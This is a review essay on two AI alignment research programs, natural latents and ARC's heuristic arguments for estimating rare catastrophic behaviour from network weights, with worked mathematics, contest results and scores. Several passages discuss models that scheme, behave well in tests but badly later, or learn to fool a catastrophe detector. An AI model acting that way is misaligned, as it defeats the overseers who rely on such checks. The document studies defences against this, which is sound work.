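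The nearest attempt was an image editor. Wentworth (2024), in *The Plan − 2024 Update*, describes spending three to four months with Lorell trying to edit natural latents inside a standard image generator. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to change one and see, for example, a person's head move. Wentworth and Lorell chose images over text because pixels have a simpler relationship to the physical world than words do.

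It "did not work very well". It worked about as well as an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits, in which any natural-looking change had been good enough. They had deliberately taken the easiest and crudest approach at every step, so when it failed they had little idea what was wrong. Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of work on simulating fluids also led to nothing notable.

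Most of the evidence people cite for the hypothesis fits the theorem's conclusion but doesn't test its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and that engineers can merge separately trained models. These findings suggest that minds often arrive at similar concepts, but they don't show that the concepts are natural latents or that the similarity would hold for a system trained very differently.

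The best-known evidence of this kind comes from work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed at MIT in 2024. They argue that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions in the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise.

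Quanta Magazine reported on the dispute over this work in January 2026. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. The similarity he describes is close to the redundancy condition, because both members of a matched pair are bound to reveal something in common, which models trained on either kind of data can learn. The overlap scores also don't test mediation, because they don't show whether the shared part explains all of the correlation. And the theorem doesn't cover these models, because a model of pictures and a model of text don't make the same predictions about the same observations.

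A philosophical argument from February 2026 goes further. On this view, models do converge, but they may be converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. People chose what to photograph and which medical scans to take, so adding more datasets of this sort doesn't make the record neutral. The argument's second point is that the best evidence concerns simple features such as edge detectors, which are close to the mathematically best way to encode an image, so agreement on them is unsurprising. The evidence for high-level concepts is much weaker.

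Some experiments count against a simple version of this argument. Networks trained entirely on computer-generated images resemble recordings from the brain's visual areas nearly as closely as networks trained on photographs do, although people wrote the software that generated the images. For alignment, it may not matter much why today's models share human concepts, as long as they do. The argument would matter more for a future system that collects its own data with its own instruments, which is also where a guarantee would be most valuable.

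Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's program in 2023, before natural latents existed. They found serious gaps in its theory, questioned its relevance to alignment and criticized its research methods, including the shortage of experiments. The theory has since improved a great deal. The earlier theorems handled approximation badly, but the current ones measure approximation error in bits. A computer has also checked the hardest proof. The program has made much less progress on experiments.

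### Having a concept and caring about it

An AI that shares a human concept may still not value what the concept refers to. The theorem is about probabilities, and its agents have no goals. A system with an excellent concept of human health could use it to run a hospital or to design a poison.

Wentworth's plan for this is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts, pick a good one as a target, and redirect the system's planning towards it. Some commenters on Wentworth's 2025 update doubt that the AI would have the right concept. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different design may be less likely to form them. Others doubt that its planning could be redirected, because values in people seem to be spread across many habits, drives and principles, and there may be no single place to write in a new goal. One reply is that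 people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests that planning is separate from valuing. The critic who raised the objection accepts this for a task that lasts ten minutes, but it is much less clear whether a small edit could give a mind a lasting goal.

The two conditions also show a problem with choosing the target. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings. Suppose half of the flawed answers in a dataset are persuasive, and two raters approve exactly the persuasive ones. If you know only that an answer is flawed, each rater has a 50% chance of approving it. Independent raters would both approve 25% of the time, but these two do so 50% of the time because the same answers fool them both. "Good" therefore fails mediation. "Seems good" satisfies it and can be inferred from either rating, so it is the natural latent over this dataset.

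Debate training addresses the same weakness by giving the judge a critic. For natural latents, the remedy would be to add observations that persuasion can't affect, such as whether a program still works a year later. For many things people care about, such observations are hard to get or come too late. A commenter on the paper makes the related point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

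### Score in December 2026

The claim to assess is that the concepts people need to direct AI systems are approximately natural latents, and that capable systems will therefore have them in a form people can recover. The hope for safety is that developers will find these concepts in a system and make them its goals.

| Trait | Score | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contact | 0 | Researchers measure both conditions in small trained networks, having said beforehand what errors would count as failure | It can't go lower |
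| Modest scope | 1 | The program offers a bounded tool, such as a test of whether one concept carries over between two given models | Wentworth and Lorell make the case for funding depend on a complete theory of agency |
| Closeness to real training | 1 | A theorem shows when gradient descent stores a natural latent in a form that is easy to read | The theorem turns out to fail for the small disagreements that real models always have |

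The image editor doesn't earn a 1 for empirical contact, because Wentworth and Lorell expected that it probably wouldn't work and drew no conclusion about the theory when it didn't. Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches could have refuted a conjecture about probability distributions, but no search of that kind can show that networks or people use natural latents.

The translation theorem alone would get a 3 for modest scope, because it bounds one quantity under stated assumptions. But a funder would mainly be paying for the larger program. Wentworth's 2025 update describes natural latents as a foothold and shifts the program's main effort to finding the next one. The stated aim in the discussion of the paper is to work out the core of a theory of agency before putting it into practice. If that larger effort fails, the theorem will still be true, but developers will have little use for it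 without a way to find natural latents in real systems.

The program gets a 1 for closeness because any model that assigns probabilities could in principle play the part of Alice or Bob. The mathematics doesn't involve weights, training data or an optimizer. The founders discourage quick applications and warn that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". Wentworth, who criticizes other alignment researchers for working on what is easy, regards this as patience. Waiting to apply the results also means that current AI systems can't provide much evidence for or against the theory, and the program has produced no safety benefit so far.

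## Heuristic arguments: estimating what a network does without sampling

Work on heuristic arguments starts from a network's weights, unlike the theory of natural latents. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use the weights to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if testers never see it happen.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how developers would use such an estimate. Suppose they have a detector $C$ that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They search for a distribution of inputs $D$ on which the model $M$ fails as often as possible, and train $M$ to fail less often on it. Both steps require the probability of catastrophe:

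$$E_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right]$$

If the failure rate is one in a trillion, random tests will almost certainly find no failures that training could correct. Running the detector on every output after release may not be practical either, because the detector can need much more compute than the model.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number $x$ up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Nobody knows how to calculate the exact chance that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, but if the two events are independent, it is about $1/(\ln N)^2$. This predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is not very surprising for such a short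 range.

This estimate relies on the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For twin primes, one connection is that if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The presumption fails for $x$ and $x+1$. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

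Christiano and colleagues want a program that does this kind of reasoning, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the terms, and it should never contradict a proof it has been given. They knew of no program that met all their conditions.

Even an ideal estimator's estimate could get worse after it is given a valid argument. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the guess to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the original guess was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore skew the estimate without saying anything false.

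### The no-coincidence principle

Presuming independence is risky without a way to discover when the presumption is wrong. ARC's answer is the no-coincidence principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states it as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it. A pattern that is far too unlikely to be luck should have a reason that someone could point out.

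For example, if being a cube and being a sum of two cubes were independent, the equation $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ should have about three solutions in positive whole numbers with $a$ and $b$ up to a million. It has none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time, but a formula also helps explain why. The formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Solutions of different sizes are therefore not independent, and if there are no small ones, there are none at all.

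The simple estimate did better on $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation had no solutions, while the estimate predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. In the smallest solution, $d$ is 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This is only modest evidence because they were judging their own arguments, and it has little bearing on neural networks. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges that the approach can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a network has an explanation. But some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average. For example, a chess program may value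 a queen at a certain number of pawns just because that worked well over many games.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

A mechanistic estimate is one that someone deduces from a network's weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC explains the difference with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. Suppose a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the estimator then runs it on 100 inputs. All 100 return 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer

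$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

For $n = 20$ this is about 0.0001. The estimator has learned 100 of the roughly one million outputs, and nothing in the weights has shown that the others are similar. If the network always returns 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

This seems perverse, because 100 random tests are strong evidence that the average is high, as Christiano and colleagues accept. But the tests don't show why the network returns 1, and a developer needs to know that if a model might behave well during tests for one reason and badly later for another.

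"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Banning random numbers wouldn't rule out sampling, since a sampler could use a fixed list of random-looking inputs. A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't draw conclusions about the rest from them. The same rule applies to individual neurons and to anything else computed from the model.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

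ARC's example of what structure can offer is a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model, the detector and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. These are minimums, because a million samples contain only one expected hit. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million samples per condition, and direct sampling would need $10^{20}$ for the same accuracy. The estimator could reduce the work further by deducing the three probabilities from the weights.

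However, the estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that had learned to misbehave only in particular circumstances might well produce this correlation. ARC therefore needs a way to track correlations through a network.

### A Gaussian through one ReLU unit

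ARC's main method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The higher ones are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

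Take two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a ReLU neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8:

1. The neuron adds its weighted inputs to get $z = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. This is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.
2. ReLU sets negative values of $z$ to zero, so the mean output is
$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$
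3. The average of $z^2$ is 1, and half of that comes from positive values. The output's variance is therefore $0.5 - 0.399^2 \approx 0.341$.

Nobody has run an input through the neuron. Sampling would take about 340,000 inputs to estimate the neuron's mean output with a typical error of 0.001.

Neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are usually correlated. Suppose a second neuron reads only $x_1$, with weight 1. Before ReLU, the covariance between the two neurons is 0.6. Each ReLU passes on small changes only when its input is positive, which is half the time, so the covariance afterwards is roughly $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. The exact covariance is 0.180. The error is much smaller when the covariance before ReLU is small, as it usually is between different neurons in a wide network with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently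 than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation for that reason.

### What the higher cumulants add

Now let a neuron in the next layer subtract the second output from the first and apply ReLU again. Treating the difference as Gaussian gives an expected output of $0.399\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference. The result depends on what the estimator has tracked:

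| What the estimator tracks | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 |
| Covariance as well, by the shortcut | 0.246 |
| The exact covariance | 0.227 |
| The fourth cumulant too | 0.206 |
| (True value) | 0.178 |

The Gaussian estimates are too high because both neurons return zero about 35% of the time. The difference is then exactly zero, which gives its distribution a spike that no Gaussian has. The third cumulant measures lopsidedness and is zero here by symmetry. The fourth, $\kappa_4$, is larger when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. It changes the estimate by

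$$-\frac{\kappa_4}{24\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma^3} \approx -0.020$$

This example is unusually hard because the last neuron has only two inputs. In a wide network, a neuron sums hundreds of outputs, and the result is normally much closer to Gaussian.

Higher cumulants can also describe several neurons at once. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins with values 1 and −1, and $Z = XY$. Any two of the three variables are independent, so all the covariances are zero, yet the product $XYZ$ is always 1. An estimator that tracks only covariances would put the product's average at 0. Including the third joint cumulant, which measures what three variables share beyond their pairwise relationships and equals 1 here, corrects the error.

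Tracking every cumulant soon takes too much computation, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. An estimator can track only the important cumulants and set the rest to zero, but this can produce impossible answers. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables of mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $X$ with $Y$ is 0.9, and so is that of $Y$ with $Z$. If the estimator sets the untracked covariance of $X$ with $Z$ to zero, it estimates the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to make such guesses for higher cumulants in general.

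The method also loses accuracy with depth because errors build up from layer to layer. Training can create patterns like $XYZ$ in which the high-order cumulants matter most, so an estimator for a trained network would need some guide to which cumulants to track.

### The matching sampling principle

In ARC's plan, that guide is an explanation $\pi$, written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. It may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about what good explanations make possible. Write $M_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, that meet these conditions for any tolerance $\varepsilon$:

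- Time: $G$ takes no longer than a constant multiple of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- Error: on average over random contexts $c$, the squared error is no greater than that of a sampler with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples:
$$E_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,E_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$
- Method: $G$ is mechanistic.

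For example, when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and it must be at least as accurate as a sampler that uses those runs.

The context $c$ is a part of the input that stays fixed while the rest, $x$, varies. ARC's first version of the principle had no contexts, so an explanation could satisfy it by simply containing the network's average output. In the final version, the estimator has to estimate the average output for a context drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are more than $10^{30}$ possible contexts, too many for the explanation to list the average for each.

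ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context, because $c$ could encode an arbitrary program that the explanation has no information about. But the average error over contexts can be small even when the error in a rare context is large, and that context might be the dangerous one.

Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so the conjecture depends entirely on the word "mechanistic", which is undefined. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, but the principle can't do that until someone defines "mechanistic".

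ARC believes the principle because it expects a circuit's structure to show what an estimator should check. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 samples. If correlations inside the circuit cause the difference, an explanation of the circuit can include them. If only the first ten bits matter and the 49% is due to chance, the explanation can identify those bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. With time for only 512 checks, it would assume that half of the remaining combinations return 1, and its estimate would be slightly better than a sampler's.

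Matching a sampler's accuracy isn't enough for estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a combination lock, where guessing that a random combination never opens it takes no work and has a tiny squared error. If the chance of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, a guess of zero has a squared error of $10^{-36}$, while a sampler with a million samples has an expected squared error of $10^{-24}$. An estimator could therefore do at least as well as the sampler by this measure and still be useless for telling a chance of $10^{-18}$ from one of $10^{-12}$. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have so much structure, but matching sampling doesn't guarantee this.

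### Train and explain

If the principle holds, a good explanation exists, but a developer still has to find it. ARC's "train and explain" version adds an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network is learning. The training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$, and the explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation. The explaining algorithm must take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition now applies to an average over seeds as well as contexts.

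Watching training may be necessary because a network's structure can be hard to find in its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC wants to record each piece of structure as training creates it. If this takes as much computation as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

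### The pipeline in June 2026

In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC described how the pieces should fit together, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The post gives a personal view rather than ARC's official position. The hoped-for pipeline is:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Turn this structure into an explanation that improves the mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the chance of catastrophe.
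4. Train the model to make that estimate acceptably small.

The estimators are the most developed part and already beat sampling on wide, fairly shallow networks with random weights. Detecting structure is much less advanced. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression, such as a short program that could have produced the weights. This is plausible for AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, because the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network. But running that program means repeating the training, so a useful explanation would also need longer programs that run faster. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

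Real data are another gap. The theory usually assumes inputs from a known distribution, but nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer would allow sampling here, because training may have shaped a model to look safe, while nature has no such pressure to fool anyone. (Deliberately poisoned data would be an exception.)

In simple cases this can save a lot of data. Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that is unknown but actually 0, and a failure occurs when an input exceeds 3. Estimating the mean from samples and calculating the failure rate from it takes about a seventieth as many samples as counting failures to reach the same accuracy. But the calculation relies on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian, and a chatbot's inputs are much harder to describe. ARC had spent little time on how to describe such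 inputs by June 2026, although Winer thinks the problem now consists of manageable technical questions.

The pipeline also needs a precise definition of good behaviour. This could be a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, even if it is too slow to use in practice. Winer calls this definition the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is rewarding a model for improving a user's situation without also rewarding it for persuading the user that things have improved.

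Mechanistic anomaly detection is the least developed part. It is meant to flag cases where a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. For example, if a camera shows a diamond in its vault, the usual reason is that the diamond is there, but someone may have tampered with the camera. Winer reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside.

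The post lists anomaly detection as optional, but ARC's 2025 plan relied on it to stop a capable model from fooling the catastrophe detector. Without it or a replacement, even a perfect estimator would measure only how often the detector raises an alarm, and a model could lower that rate by learning to fool the detector.

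## Heuristic arguments: results so far and score

ARC's methods have beaten sampling in theorems and experiments, but mostly on random networks and random mathematical problems. A network with random weights has no learned structure, so an estimator can work without an explanation. ARC treats such networks as the base case for a theory of trained ones. It changed its target several times before arriving at this problem.

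### How the target changed

ARC's first target was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its ordinary outputs leave this out. ARC held a contest for ideas in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its researchers rejected any algorithm if they could think of a plausible way it would eventually fail. ARC explained that this method rules out most ideas on paper but can miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models. The method also left little to test, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the problem as philosophically sensible but hard to translate into experiments on current models.

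ARC began aiming for a formal language for explanations with its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. For a time it described its work as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, in which engineers prove that software meets a specification. David Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, recalls in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC made the formal language a lower priority. ARC turned to small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

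In the same period ARC published its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. The team estimated how often a small transformer's top choice for the next word would be a particular rare word. Searching for inputs that produce the word worked best. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity did less well, but both methods beat naive sampling. The networks were trained, so in that respect the experiments went further than most of ARC's later work. But the team only measured the advantage over naive sampling and did not prove it, and the best method still relied on running inputs through the network.

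In 2025 ARC made beating sampling its main goal. ARC acknowledges that until then it had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers problems of estimating the average of a product of many random factors. In one problem, $k$ random planes through the origin each divide space into two half-spaces, and the task is to estimate what share of directions lies on the chosen side of every plane. This is also the probability that all $k$ neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active. If the half-spaces were independent, the answer would be $1/2^k$. But two half-spaces whose defining vectors are 60° apart share a third of all directions, not a quarter, so the estimator has to account for the angles between all the vectors at once.

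ARC's algorithm multiplies in one half-space at a time. After each step it replaces the product so far with the best approximation by a polynomial of limited degree, which keeps the calculation manageable. At the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. The general version of the method uses the distribution of the remaining factors to decide what to keep at each step, so it can drop information that would hardly affect the final average.

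The same approach works for counting the solutions of random logical formulas. Each clause in these formulas joins three conditions with "or", so it rules out one assignment in eight. With 20 variables and 60 clauses, the average number of solutions over all such formulas is

$$2^{20} \times (7/8)^{60} \approx 350$$

That average is easy to calculate, but estimating the number for one particular formula is hard. Similarly, most theory of neural networks averages over random weights, while ARC's estimators use the weights of one particular network.

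ARC also tried estimating permanents. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and column. In 2025 ARC reported success with random matrices of 1s and −1s. That case turned out to be trivial because the products are uncorrelated, so an estimator can compute as many as it has time for and guess zero for the rest. ARC's method does worse than sampling on matrices of 0s and 1s, where products that share entries are correlated. For half-spaces and formulas, it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

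### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result is the work on cumulant propagation by Wu and colleagues, who prove two theorems about networks of fixed depth as the width $n$ (the number of neurons in each layer) grows. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and a basic version of their algorithm matches this. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, as long as $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$. Sampling would need roughly $n^2$ samples to be that accurate, or about 65,000 at width 256, so this guarantee applies only to precise estimates.

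The theorems assume polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which isn't polynomial. Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples, for five sets of random weights at width 256. With two hidden layers, the compact version was about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times more accurate. With eight, it was less accurate than sampling once it tracked fourth cumulants. The savings are in arithmetic rather than time, because the current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that add little to the total arithmetic.

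The theory also improved the algorithm. It showed that the obvious version would handle repeated neurons badly, since a neuron's correlation with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues added two corrections for this. When they tested the algorithm without the corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

Squared error measures accuracy on rare events poorly, so Wu and colleagues tested rare events separately. They made the network return 1 only when a value exceeded 3, and gave the estimator about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The estimator's relative error was still under 30% at a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and the estimator beat every alternative down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

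They also used the estimates for training. A network of width 8 learned to imitate a random one of width 16 by lowering an estimated loss, without seeing any sample inputs. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the estimates get worse as training makes the smaller network less random, which would be a serious problem for the larger plan.

### One trained layer

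In its first serious attempt at trained weights in the new framework, ARC studies a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones.

Instead it approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation includes the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn alongside gradient descent. Each cumulant of the output is then an infinite sum of combinations of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise it has to identify which terms it can skip. In 2025 ARC had solved this problem only partly and only in theory, and warned that the finished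 algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

| Problem | Weights | Compared with sampling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words from small language models | Trained | Better than naive sampling | Measured |
| Half-spaces | Random | About equal or better | Worked out on paper and measured |
| Logical formulas | Random | About equal or better | Worked out on paper |
| Permanents of 0s and 1s | Random | Worse | Worked out on paper |
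| Wide networks with few layers | Random | Better | Proved for polynomial activations, measured for ReLU |
| Two-layer networks | First layer random, second trained | Not yet known | Partly worked out on paper |

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders through a contest on AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that read the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of a fixed computing budget that the program used, with a minimum set for that share. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

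Phase 1, in June and July, used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods were mostly variants of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of the strongest published entries, which replaced random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

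Tracking cumulants worked poorly at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that tracking third cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold in networks with 4 layers but only 1.3-fold in those with 32. Tracking fourth cumulants took more than 122 gigabytes of memory. Mechanistic estimates were more useful as an aid to sampling. One contestant used an estimate of the sixth layer to correct a sampler, which gave a 2.4-fold improvement in a held-out test.

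For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $K$ is the highest order of cumulant the algorithm tracks. The ratio $L/n$ was 32/256, or 1/8, in Phase 1 and 16/1,024, or 1/64, in Phase 2. With third cumulants, the conjectured limit on the error is therefore 512 times lower. The new ratio is also the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's own algorithm had done well.

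The change had the intended effect. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a cumulant method that was then about tenth on the public leaderboard. It scored about 200 times better than pure sampling and 70 times better than the covariance method in ARC's starter kit. ARC's published algorithm for third cumulants would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into reducing the computation it required. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

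A shortcut for fourth cumulants roughly halved the error of 504aldo's method. But 504aldo fitted the shortcut to eight sample networks and doesn't know why it works. This is awkward for ARC, because a rule that assumes new networks resemble those eight isn't fully mechanistic. The leaderboard scores are also provisional, since AIcrowd awards the prizes based on results on new networks.

Phase 1 was the better test of ARC's expectation because the organizers had not yet adjusted the networks to suit ARC's methods. Sampling won, although six weeks of competition can't show what the best possible algorithm is. Phase 2 is more useful for learning where cumulant methods work. Neither phase involved trained weights or explanations.

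### Has the claim become more modest?

The new goal is much easier to check, because anyone can compare an estimator with a sampler. ARC's favoured approach lost in Phase 1. A theorem about wide random networks is also a modest claim, but nobody deploys random networks, and the matching sampling principle is far broader. ARC points out that one special case would be a single estimator for all time-limited computer programs, and that solving this case would prove the whole principle.

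ARC has broadened its claim in one respect. It used to accept that some facts inside a network, such as the value a chess program assigns to a queen, might have no explanation. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's essay, a researcher who had returned to ARC writes that it now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to deduce how much less often a chess model wins after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. The researcher concedes that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

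The 2025 change therefore gave ARC a narrower intermediate target, but its larger claim stayed the same. The work could still produce useful results early. Another ARC researcher argues in the same discussion that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful even if the current safety plan failed. Matolcsi is very pessimistic about the full plan but thinks it might produce a useful technique for interpreting networks.

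### Objections to finding explanations

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. The argument for the second bet is that mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can find their explanations too.

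The historical record may be biased, because people remember the patterns they managed to explain. Matolcsi gives a possible counterexample. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square matrix of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed it, but ARC looked for a simple reason and couldn't find one. Neural networks are even further from being fully explained. Christiano notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can deduce the rate from its weights.

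Matolcsi also asks how a search with a limited budget would select what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards elegant explanations might use up its budget finding that connection. A search that rewards only explanations of good performance might miss a rare tendency to scheme, because scheming hardly affects performance in training. ARC would need a prior that reliably leads the search to scheming but not to other details that don't affect performance. Matolcsi doesn't see where such a prior would come from.

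An early reply was that gradient descent already makes similar choices when a network memorizes some facts and derives others, so a search run alongside it could copy those choices. Matolcsi answered that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out scheming. According to the 2026 comment, ARC no longer needs to choose, because an explanation about as long as the network should cover everything training built into it, and the estimator can handle unstructured details by computing for longer. If that works, scheming needs no special treatment. But this approach requires a complete account of a network that may have a trillion weights, which makes the bet on finding explanations riskier.

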